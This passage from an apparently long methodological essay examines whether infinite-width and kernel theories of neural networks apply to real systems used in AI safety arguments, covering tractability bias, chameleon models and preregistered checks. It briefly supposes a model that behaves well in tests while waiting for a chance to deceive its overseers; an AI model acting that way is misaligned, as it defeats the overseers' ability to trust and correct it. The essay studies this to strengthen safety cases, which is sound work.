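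Sernau trained a six-layer transformer on web text and replaced only its fully connected blocks. Blocks based on the standard NTK did worse than ordinary blocks whose first layer stayed frozen at random values. Neither kind learned features, so a lack of feature learning cannot explain the difference. A kernel modelled on Adam closely matched the frozen blocks at many widths. Sernau left open the comparison that matters most here, which is whether that kernel would also match blocks that learn features as the width goes to infinity.

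Earlier and later work answers part of this case by showing that changing the optimizer does not make the features move in the kernel limit. *Tensor Programs IVb* had already proved this for Adam. Sernau accepts this but denies that it matters.

A stronger answer concerns the amount of data. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, considers every predictor of the form

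f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

however the coefficients αᵢ are chosen. Sernau's Adam kernel has this form, because the optimizer affects only the coefficients. With n training examples, such predictors span at most n dimensions. Parity functions are all perpendicular to one another, so a space of n dimensions cannot come close to many more than n of them. There are 19,600 ways to choose three relevant bits out of 50. To guarantee a mean squared error of at most 0.1 on each of these parities, any fixed kernel needs at least 0.9 × 19,600 = 17,640 examples.

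*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) and *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023) also prove lower bounds that hold for any choice of coefficients. An infinitely wide final layer may be able to represent the right function, but a small dataset is not enough to determine which features it should use.

The two explanations also overlap. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam learns richer features than SGD, so a better optimizer may help partly through feature learning. Still, Sernau's experiment shows that the optimizer is another possible cause of an accuracy gap between a network and its kernel.

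In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) suggest a different objection, that the division into lazy and feature-learning regimes may be too simple. They find that in very wide networks each neuron's movement vanishes, but the combined movement of the last hidden layer does not. For example, if 10,000 neurons each move by 0.01, the layer's activation vector moves a distance of 1. But if each activation started with a size of about 1, the vector's length was about 100, so it changed by only 1%, and this percentage keeps shrinking as width grows. The combined movement is therefore compatible with a fixed kernel.

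### Infinite-width limits with feature learning

If no fixed kernel will do, the developer needs a theory in which features change. Under the μP scaling, the neurons in each layer of an infinitely wide network behave like independent draws from one probability distribution, which changes during training. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, give the equations for small gradient steps. Without weight decay, the input h to a neuron at time t is

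h(t) = ξ(t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σⱼ Δⱼ(s) gⱼ(s) Φⱼ(t, s) ds

Here ξ is the part that comes from the random initial weights. The integral adds up what the neuron has learned from each training example j. In it, Δⱼ is the error signal, gⱼ is the output's sensitivity to the neuron, and Φⱼ is the similarity between the features of example j and those of the current input. The constant γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning, and the theory becomes the lazy one as γ₀ approaches zero.

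*Tensor Programs IVb* derives the limit for any standard architecture, but holds the number of training steps fixed as width grows. For transformers, the user also has to choose which quantity to take to infinity. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, found that taking the number of attention heads, the size of each head or the number of layers to infinity leads to different limits.

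Solving these equations for a large model is impractical, so the largest tests are indirect. Vyas and colleagues (2023) trained μP networks of different widths and compared their losses, outputs on individual inputs and internal features. They took agreement as a sign that the networks were close to the limit. Residual networks agreed at widths of about 128 and above for one pass through the five million CIFAR-5m images, and at about 512 and above for four passes through ImageNet. Transformers needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

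On the harder tasks, narrower networks gradually fell behind during training, and averaging many of them did not close the gap. When the networks saw the same data repeatedly, their training losses did not converge even at the largest widths. A developer can run the same test by training copies of the system at several widths and comparing their outputs on the inputs the safety claim covers.

Hyperparameter transfer has been tested at a larger scale. *σTransfer* (2026) describes earlier work that tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. This is weak evidence that the limit describes the larger model's behaviour:

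- *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes that stable activations do not guarantee transfer, especially when training steps far outnumber the width.
- *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) points out that the theory does not predict how quickly the best settings converge as models grow.
- *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that transfer works mainly early in training unless developers adjust the weight decay.
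- Shigida and colleagues cite a large 2024 evaluation in which a scaling based on different assumptions did no worse than μP.

### Kernels that adapt to the data

Lauditi and colleagues also show that a network with feature learning can end training as a kernel predictor, but with a kernel that the data have shaped. With squared loss, the pull of weight decay (of strength λ) balances the push from the remaining error when

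λc f(X) = K(X, X) (Y − f(X))

where c is a constant set by the architecture and K is the NTK at the end of training. The prediction at a new input is then

f(x) = K(x, X) [K(X, X) + λcI]⁻¹ Y

This resembles the earlier kernel formula, but K now depends on the targets. The result fails without weight decay, because the influence of the random initial weights never disappears.

The other conditions are infinite width with a fixed dataset, the μP scaling, small gradient steps and training to convergence. The tests used small problems: a two-layer network of width 5,000 on two classes of CIFAR-10 images, a two-layer convolutional network, and a five-layer network trained on 1,000 images. The last test used a related Bayesian version of the theory. Lauditi and colleagues started the solver for that version from the trained network's kernels with some noise added, and the solver returned to the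 original kernels. This shows the theory is consistent with the trained network, but not that it could have predicted those kernels in advance.

A developer with the trained weights can skip that calculation and instead measure the empirical NTK at the final checkpoint, put it into the formula, and compare the predictions with the network's outputs on new inputs. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, this theory cannot replace the fixed kernel either.

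### Networks with about as many examples as neurons

Both of those theories let width grow while the dataset stays the same size. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, let the two grow in proportion. For a fully connected network with L hidden layers and one output, they multiply the NNGP kernel by a single number:

K_R = Q · K_NNGP, with Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

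Each hidden layer has its own factor q, which equals 1 when the network's width is much larger than the size of its dataset. In the theory, the values of q are those that best balance their probability in a random network against their fit to the data. For convolutional networks, a table of factors replaces q and can change how parts of an image interact.

The theory assumes squared loss and a network drawn from the Bayesian posterior. It also approximates the random variation of the kernels by treating it as if the network were linear. Baglioni and colleagues tested networks with up to about ten layers, widths from 200 to 4,000 and about 1,000 training examples. The theory's predictions were generally accurate when there was at most about one example per neuron in a layer.

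At 2.5 examples per neuron, the theory failed in two ways for deep networks. On random data, its error predictions gradually became less accurate as layers were added. On CIFAR-10 images, networks with six or more layers could match the theory for up to millions of updates and then suddenly perform better than it predicted, so a test that ended before the change would have seemed to confirm the theory.

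In a four-layer μP network, the theory also predicted the test error well without describing the features. The features had clearly separated into two classes, but the theory's kernel kept its original pattern and changed only in size. A safety argument about what a network represents internally could not use this result.

Large language models are far outside the tested range. A model of width 10,000 trained on 10 trillion tokens has a billion tokens per neuron in a layer. Baglioni and colleagues say that pretraining on extreme amounts of data may need a theory in which the data grow with the square of the width. Fine-tuning the same model on 5,000 examples would give 0.5 examples per neuron, but it would start from pretrained weights, which the theory does not cover.

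### Look for conclusions that several theories share

A developer who cannot tell which theory applies can check whether the conclusion holds under each one. This works best when the theories differ on the doubtful assumption.

Take the earlier example with training inputs A and B, labelled +1 and −1, and a test input with kernel values of 0.52 and 0.48. The fixed kernel predicts +0.4. Multiplying the whole kernel by Q leaves this prediction unchanged when there is no noise. Now suppose the network learns a feature that separates A from B, with values of 1 at A, −1 at B and −0.5 at the test input. Adding the products of these values to the kernel changes 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.02 and 0.98, and the prediction becomes

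(0.02 − 0.98) / 2.1 ≈ −0.46

The first two theories both predict a positive output, but an adaptive kernel can reverse its sign. Published findings also conflict on how feature learning affects the average output. Baglioni and colleagues found that feature learning mainly reduced the variation between sampled networks and left the average prediction similar. Lauditi and colleagues found that the lazy theory did not describe their networks' predictions well. Both used pictures of cars and planes, but with different depths and training procedures, so neither result refutes the other. Until someone resolves this conflict, a safety argument about the average output should hold under both theories.

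Agreement between theories doesn't help when the system violates an assumption they share. For example, the formulas above all use squared loss, so their agreement would be weak evidence about a model trained with cross-entropy.

### Keep the argument as a hypothesis

If none of these options works, the argument can still suggest experiments, but the safety case can no longer count it as evidence. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, offer a cheap source of such hypotheses. For Bayesian networks, they derive an approximate minimum number of examples needed to learn a target function:

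n ≳ (2r/e) · ln(1/p)

Here p is the probability that a random network already closely matches the target, r is the ridge strength, and e is the average squared error of random networks on the training data. If r equals e and p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, learning takes at least about 4,600 examples. The bound becomes useless as r approaches zero.

Rubin and colleagues estimate p with simple scaling arguments, which they checked on two- and three-layer networks, attention heads and convolutional networks. Citing Mingard and colleagues, they use Bayesian networks as a stand-in for networks trained by SGD, so their method also relies on being in a regime where that substitution is accurate. A developer could use the method to roughly estimate how many examples would teach an unwanted behaviour, then train small models on numbers of examples below and above that estimate. The safety case would rest on the results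 of those experiments.

### What to record

Whatever the outcome, the developer should record enough for someone else to repeat the check. The record should include failed measurements, because a developer who tries five measures and reports only the one that passed misleads readers. The invented example below concerns an argument that fine-tuning a shop's assistant will not make it reveal other customers' details. The refusal margin is the model's score for refusing minus its score for complying.

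| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System version | Order Assistant 2.3, 400 million weights, with the file's checksum |
| Training stage | Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 order-handling conversations |
| Claim and theory | The assistant will still refuse requests for other customers' details; the argument uses the fixed-kernel theory of fine-tuning |
| Inputs | 1,000 requests for such details: 850 in English and 150 in other languages |
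| Reference checkpoint | The weights just before fine-tuning |
| Measure | Difference in refusal margin between the model and its linearized twin, for each request |
| Tolerance | At most 1.0 on every request, set on 2 November 2026, before the main run; the twin's smallest margin in a pilot run was 2.0 |
| Result | Failed: the largest difference was 0.6 in English and 1.7 in other languages, with 9 requests above 1.0; the model still refused all 1,000 |
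| Decision | Restrict the claim to English if 1,000 new English requests pass; until then, a separate program blocks access to other customers' records in every language |
| Repeat the check after | Any further training, a change to the stored weights, a new system prompt, a new group of users or a change to the claim |

The last row includes changes made without further training. A new system prompt becomes part of every input, so the earlier measurements no longer cover the inputs the model receives. Storing the weights with fewer digits can change the outputs. A correction to the theorem, or a new experiment showing that it fails in similar systems, is also a reason to reopen the check. Moving the model to a faster server does not require a new check if its outputs stay the same.

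## Why researchers choose tractable regimes, and how to guard against it

Researchers adopted many of the regime premises discussed so far because a theorem was available, before anyone had compared its conditions with a real system. A regime is tractable if researchers can do the mathematics in it. Tractability bias is the tendency to describe a system with a theory that researchers can solve, whether or not the system meets the theory's conditions. This can happen without dishonesty, because each step towards it can be reasonable.

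### How a solvable case comes to stand for real networks

Theorists can prove theorems only where the mathematics is manageable. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky write in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (2024) that theorists choose assumptions partly because they seem to match practice and partly because they are convenient to analyse. Training with a fixed kernel has an exact solution, so many of the exact results about trained networks concern the lazy regime.

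Anyone who needs a theorem for a safety argument has to choose from the ones that exist. Hubinger acknowledged this when he asked for a prior that is still simple enough to reason about and as close as possible to deep learning.

Memory also limits tests of kernel theories. A kernel over n images has n² entries for each output. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is 2.5 billion numbers, or about 10 gigabytes. For the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, it is about 7 terabytes. Researchers therefore have a good practical reason to use small datasets, which is also where Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that linearized networks compete best with ordinary ones.

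Tran and colleagues show how much the choice of task can matter in another part of deep learning theory. Many proofs that gradient descent finds a good solution assume that the loss is convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl. The loss of a neural network is not convex, but many of these proofs use convexity only to obtain one inequality, which might hold anyway. To check, Tran and colleagues measured

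convexity ratio = Σₜ ∇F(xₜ) · (xₜ − x*) / Σₜ (F(xₜ) − F(x*))

where F is the loss, xₜ is the list of weights at step t, and x* is the final list from an earlier run. A convex loss gives a ratio of at least 1. With a ratio of 0.1 the proofs still work, but their bounds become ten times looser. With a negative ratio they fail, because the gradient steps tend to point away from x*. The researchers also tested whether the loss looked convex between one step and the next.

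| Network and data | Convex from step to step? | Convexity ratio | Do the proofs still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Yes | Above 0.5 | Yes |
| BERT, a language model | On and off | Above 0.1 | Yes, with much looser bounds |
| GPT-2, a language model | Yes | Negative | No |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | No | Also far from convex | No |

Someone who tested this network only on CIFAR-10 would have concluded that the convex theory describes it well, but the theory does not describe the same architecture well on ImageNet. Dataset size does not fully explain the results, since both language models trained on text collections too large to go through even once. GPT-2 passes the step-to-step test but fails the test that matters for the proofs, so a researcher could get either answer by choosing which test to use.

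People can also drop the conditions when they describe someone else's result. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes a description of how this happens in economics. Q proves that X follows from certain assumptions. Other people then write "Q shows that X", and some readers come to treat X as a plausible statement about the world.

Deep learning has its own examples. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) states that recent evidence suggests language model fine-tuning is nearly linearized. One of the two studies it cites, by Malladi and colleagues, found kernel behavior on 8 of 14 tasks, in one model with 125 million weights, using small training sets. The summary doesn't mention these conditions. Jacot is one of the 14 theorists who wrote it, so ignorance of the kernel theory does not explain the omission. A wish to defend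 the theory is not always the reason either, since interstice, a critic of the theory, quoted the accuracy gap for an unusually wide network, although the larger gap at standard width would have supported the criticism better.

### What nobody has counted

These examples show that each step happens, but nobody appears to have counted how often. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a book that tries to provide a more realistic theory, argues that theorists' assumptions are often too unrealistic for their conclusions to matter for real networks. A contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) thought that theory had not yet caught up with the deep learning of 2014. Both are expert opinions rather than counts. Tran and colleagues come closest to a survey. They report that none of the assumptions they tested reliably predicted optimization performance,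 but they tested a few common assumptions rather than a sample of the literature. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* also tested selected theories.

Theorists' motives are also conjecture. A theorist may study the kernel limit because it is solvable, because they think real networks are close to it (the reason Lee and colleagues gave in 2019), or because they need a starting point for something harder. A survey could settle some of this by randomly sampling theory papers, listing the conditions of each theorem, and recording whether any experiment measured them. It could then check how many citing papers repeat the conditions.

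### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

Economists have argued about the same problem since 1953, when Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions in an essay on method. He held that a theory is realistic enough if it predicts well enough for the purpose, or better than the alternatives. His best-known example, which Evonomics reprints, is an expert billiard player whose shots can be predicted by assuming that he solves the equations of motion in his head. The player doesn't solve them, but he wouldn't be an expert unless he could somehow reach nearly the same result.

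This defence works well for choosing a learning rate. A developer who uses an infinite-width theory to set the rate finds out fairly soon whether training went well, and then has little reason to care that the network's width is finite.

Testing a theory by its predictions works badly when the prediction is that a model will not deceive its overseers once it has a real opportunity. The developer cannot check this before deployment, and if the prediction is false, the first sign may be the disaster that the safety argument was supposed to rule out. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence, since a model waiting for an opportunity to deceive would also behave well.

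Testing a different prediction of the same theory helps only if both predictions depend on the doubtful assumption in the same way. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the initial kernel can rank tasks correctly by difficulty even when its predictions of accuracy are far off, so a successful test of the ranking may give false confidence in the predicted accuracy.

For many safety claims, assumptions are easier to check than predictions, which is the opposite of what Friedman's advice assumes. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. A developer can measure kernel drift now, while the claim about deception may concern a situation that has never occurred. In that case only the assumptions can be tested, and a developer who declines to test them on Friedman's grounds has very little evidence to offer.

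### Pfleiderer's chameleons

The finance professor Paul Pfleiderer, whose description Foss quotes, distinguishes two uses of a model in *Chameleons* (2020), an essay that had circulated since 2014. People use a "bookshelf" model only to work out what follows from some assumptions, so nobody can fault it for being unrealistic. Before anyone applies it to the world, however, it should pass a filter that checks whether its assumptions fit what we already know and whether it leaves out anything important. A chameleon is a model that people apply to the world without this filter. When a critic questions its assumptions, its defenders reply that it is only a bookshelf model, but afterwards they go back to using it to draw conclusions about banks.

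This resembles the change that Musgrave described, in which an assumption about negligible effects gradually becomes a mere heuristic, except that a chameleon can change back. Stating the regime premise in writing in a safety case makes it harder for the safety case's author to treat the theorem as a thought experiment in one meeting and as evidence in the next.

Pfleiderer argues that nobody judges models by their predictions alone. Given enough candidates, some absurd model, such as one based on the height of the previous year's male Oscar winners, will predict inflation well. A few years of new data will rule out many absurd models but not all. We reject the rest because we know that actors' heights don't set prices, which is a judgement about the models' assumptions.

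He also answers the billiard example. A player who takes 100 shots an hour for 10,000 hours has made a million attempts and seen the result of each almost immediately. A company's finance chief makes a few large borrowing decisions a year and may never learn whether they were right. Saying that someone acts as if he had solved the equations is reasonable for the player but much less so for the finance chief.

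The claim that SGD behaves as if it sampled from a Bayesian posterior has been tested much more thoroughly for common functions than for rare ones. Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks on one task, so they could check the claim many times for functions that training finds often. A harmful function that training finds once in a billion runs would almost certainly not appear among those networks. We would therefore have little evidence that the claim holds for that function, even if it is accurate for common ones.

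An assumption chosen for tractability still has to pass the filter. Pfleiderer compares relying on such assumptions to looking for lost keys under a street lamp when you know you dropped them in the dark. He accepts that convenient assumptions can be a virtue in a bookshelf model, which is meant to build intuition.

*Chameleon models in economics* (Hatcher and Minford, 2023) objects to rejecting models in advance and recommends testing them rigorously wherever possible. This disagreement with Pfleiderer matters for an outsider who cannot get the weights, but hardly matters for a developer with the checkpoints, because Pfleiderer's filter and the recommended test both require measuring whether the system meets the conditions. Pfleiderer denies that an untested model deserves the same credence as any other, which seems right in a safety case because the developer is asking other people to accept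 the risk.

A better objection to the filter is that common sense would have rejected quantum mechanics. Pfleiderer replies that physicists accept the theory because experiments have confirmed its predictions to many decimal places, and economists rarely have data like that. Deep learning is between physics and economics. Experiments on ordinary performance are plentiful, but intuition has a poor record, since networks train and generalize better than the classical theories could explain. A filter for safety arguments should therefore rely on measurements, such as the evidence that features change in pretraining, and not on whether an assumption sounds plausible.

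To decide how strict to be about an assumption, Paul Krugman suggests asking, "Is it realistic enough for what I'm trying to do?" (quoted in the Japanese blog post *カメレオン*, 2014). The blog post *Chameleon models* (2014) adds that assumptions matter more when the stakes are larger. For a regime premise, the tolerance sets a numerical threshold for "realistic enough".

### What idealized theory is good for

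Solvable cases are still worth studying. Simon and colleagues compare them to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and which taught them what to look for in atoms they could not solve. The kernel theory shows how a network's architecture produces an inductive bias. It also reproduces effects first seen in practice, including double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows.

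An exact solution also makes it easier to see what is missing. In the kernel limit the features provably stay fixed, so when a real network needs far fewer examples than its kernel, feature learning is an obvious possible explanation, though Sernau's work on optimizers shows it is not the only one. Simon and colleagues list the theory's failures plainly, including that it avoids the difficulties of non-convex training.

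They also describe how work on infinite width led to maximal-update scaling, which practitioners use. The first limits kept the features fixed, which suggested that these were the wrong limits to study, so researchers looked for limits in which features change. The history is a little more complicated, because several groups had already published feature-learning limits for shallow networks in 2018, the year of the NTK paper. Still, having both kinds of limit allowed Yang and Hu to ask which scalings lead to which.

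The economist Dani Rodrik told Prospect that a model captures one causal effect among many and is most useful where that effect dominates. Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to a material under load. A small force deforms the material in proportion to the force and leaves its internal structure the same, but a large force changes the structure. Engineers routinely use the simple law for small forces without being accused of bias, because they check that the load is small enough. Researchers can study the kernel limit without such a check, but they need one before applying their results to a deployed model.

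Even the kind of mature theory that Simon and colleagues want might not suit every safety claim. They favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case bounds, and they expect the theory to fail for small, handcrafted or otherwise special systems. Safety researchers often want to know about the worst case, and they often study handcrafted systems, such as small models in which they planted a backdoor. Simon and colleagues do want theorists to teach a theory's limits along with it.

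### Safeguards and what they cost

The problem is easiest to prevent before anyone has picked a theorem. A developer writing a safety argument can first describe the target system (its architecture, optimizer, loss, data and stages of training) and then look for a theory whose conditions match. Working in the other direction, from a desired conclusion to the assumptions that would produce it, is legitimate research, but Pfleiderer warns that one can find assumptions to support almost any result. A developer who starts from the system may find no suitable theorem. This is likely for a large transformer that went through several stages of training, and the developer will then have to rely on other evidence.

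Stating the regime premise in the abstract takes a sentence and makes the result sound less impressive, and conference rules do not require it. The checklist printed in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) includes an item on stating or referencing all assumptions in theorems, and that paper's answer points to its appendices. This helps people who read the proofs, but people who read only the abstract tend to miss the conditions. For the invented shop assistant, the sentence could be: "We assume that fine-tuning is close to linear, and this assumption failed on 9 of 1,000 test requests."

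Fixing the test in advance means writing down the measure, the inputs and the tolerance before the main run. Suppose a developer can choose among five independent measures, and each has a 20% chance of passing a system that is outside the regime. If the developer runs all five and reports the best, the chance of a false pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Choosing one beforehand keeps it at 20%. This gives up some flexibility, since the chosen measure may be a poor one, but the developer can still add a better one later, as long as they report both results and which came first. Tran and colleagues advise choosing a measure of the quantity that the proof uses.

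A critic should choose at least some of the tasks, because someone who believes in the kernel theory will naturally think of handwritten digits, while someone who doubts it will think of sparse parities. The critic needs time, computing power and access to the system, and a company may not want to give an opponent all three. Critics can also choose unfairly, by picking tasks irrelevant to the safety claim. Both sides can limit this by first agreeing on the range of relevant inputs and then letting the critic choose within it.

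A developer can also check whether the theory correctly predicts something that a doubter would not expect. With standard settings, the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider. Maximal-update theory predicted that under its own scaling the best rate would stay nearly the same, and Simon and colleagues reproduce experiments that agree with this prediction. The kernel limit also led to a surprising prediction, that pretraining gives no advantage once a new output layer replaces the old one, but everyday practice contradicts it. This safeguard requires the developer to find a doubter, record what they expect, and pay for an experiment that may contradict the theory. The experiment may also have little to do with safety. Correctly predicting the best learning rate is a real success for maximal-update theory, but a developer can learn almost nothing from it about whether the model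 will deceive anyone.
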